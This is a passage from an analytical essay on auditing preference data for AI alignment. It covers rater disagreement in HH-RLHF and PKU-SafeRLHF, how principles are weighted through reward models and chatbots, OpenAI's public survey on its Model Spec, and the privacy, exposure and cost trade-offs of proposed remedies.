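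arbitrariness = consensus pairs where the rater chose the other response / all consensus pairs where she chose

The result was 28.9 percent for HH-RLHF. For PKU-SafeRLHF, it was 14.4 percent for overall preferences, 20.0 percent for the separate helpfulness labels and 14.0 percent for the safety labels.

"Arbitrariness" is a loaded name for this number. Neither project gave its raters the 21 principles, so a rater could have gone against the consensus for a good reason that the list leaves out. The rater could also have made a mistake, or GPT-4o could have misread the pair. Careless clicking alone probably doesn't explain the HH-RLHF figure, because random choices go against the consensus only half the time, so about 58 percent of labels would have to be random. An auditor could show a sample of these pairs to new raters and ask for reasons. If many gave the same reason, the company would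 have found a missing principle.

To weigh conflicting principles, the paper fits a Bradley–Terry model that compares principles instead of responses. A principle gets a high weight if raters usually side with it in these conflicts. In HH-RLHF, raters gave the most weight to rejecting conspiracy theories, racism, sexism and cruelty, and the least to helpfulness, obedience and free speech. That order is unsurprising in data about harm, but a company could compare it with the order it intended.

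The paper also tracked these priorities through training. Two reward models trained on HH-RLHF ordered 14 and 21 percent of principle pairs differently from the human raters. The researchers then used the reward models to train two small chatbots and asked the chatbots to compare responses. The chatbots' orderings differed from the raters' on 71 and 44 percent of principle pairs, compared with 69 and 39 percent before training. So even judgments that reach the reward model may not reach the chatbot. The evidence is limited, because a chatbot can learn to write better answers without getting better at comparing them, and newer models would probably do better at both.

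### Asking the public about the rules

An audit can find a doubtful rule, but someone still has to decide whether to change it. After its 2025 survey of public views, OpenAI used two methods to turn participants' disagreements with the Model Spec into proposed changes. In the first, a reasoning model looked for patterns, drafted new wording and tested whether a model applying that wording agreed more closely with participants. In the second, a researcher read the responses and drafted changes, and a model checked them against participants' written reasons.

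The researcher noticed things that the automated method missed, and inferred in one conversation that people wanted the chatbot to respond to indirect signs of suicidal intent. But a researcher can't read hundreds of thousands of rankings. OpenAI didn't show participants its final proposals, and it acknowledges that its interpretation may not match what they meant.

One adopted change concerned political persuasion. According to OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a vendor's summary of the announcement, the old text allowed general persuasive political content that didn't exploit the characteristics of a person or group. The new text allows content for a broad audience on the same condition, and adds that this applies to any topic, politician or party. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) also reports an update to the guidelines on political content.

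Many participants also favored political content tailored to particular people, which OpenAI rejected because of the risk of mass manipulation. A large share supported erotica for consenting adults. OpenAI deferred that change, although it said the idea matched its existing intentions. In October 2025 it announced that ChatGPT would allow erotic content, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company was "not the elected moral police of the world", as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) reported in Fortune. The survey may have encouraged that decision, but it can't have been the only cause if OpenAI already leaned that way.

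So the clearest change clarified a rule OpenAI already held, while OpenAI deferred or did not adopt the proposals that departed further from its policy. OpenAI says changes to its highest-level rules are also less likely to pass. In Coyne's terms, participants gave evidence but did not exercise authority. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* lists collective alignment among the public feedback methods the company is still investing in.

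Researchers could test each proposal better by going back to the participants with the new wording, examples of what it permits and the main argument against it. The participants could then weigh the trade-offs that the first round left out.

### What the remedies cost

Jury learning needs personal information about raters. The dataset that Gordon and colleagues used recorded each rater's gender, race, education, politics, age, parenthood and view of religion, and the software lets a developer open one juror's profile and read all of that juror's ratings. A few of those traits could identify someone in a small group. A company can replace names with random codes, restrict access and let raters skip questions about themselves, but each measure makes it harder to study small groups, whose judgments are often the ones that majority voting discards.

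Asking raters for opinions on forbidden responses also exposes them to those responses, which is harmless for ibuprofen but not for descriptions of abuse. Rule-based rewards require less of this exposure. Researchers labeled only 518 responses by hand to tune the grader, while the human safety data required raters to score four responses to each of several thousand prompts. For the worst material, a company can let the grader apply a rule that few people dispute and ask raters only about rules in real doubt.

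Cost is a smaller obstacle for a sample than for a whole dataset. Collecting opinions on 100 rules would take 2,500 hours, at 25 hours per rule. Asking five people about every comparison instead of one would multiply a company's labeling bill by five. Some of the extra work would also replace labels that a company now pays for and then discards because raters disagree.

Raters will also agree less when they give their own opinions than when they apply a rule. If 95 percent of raters would choose the same response, a majority of a three-person panel will choose it 99 percent of the time. If 70 percent would, that falls to 78 percent, and reaching 99 percent takes a panel of about 30. A company should therefore store these opinions separately from its main training data and record which instructions each rater saw.
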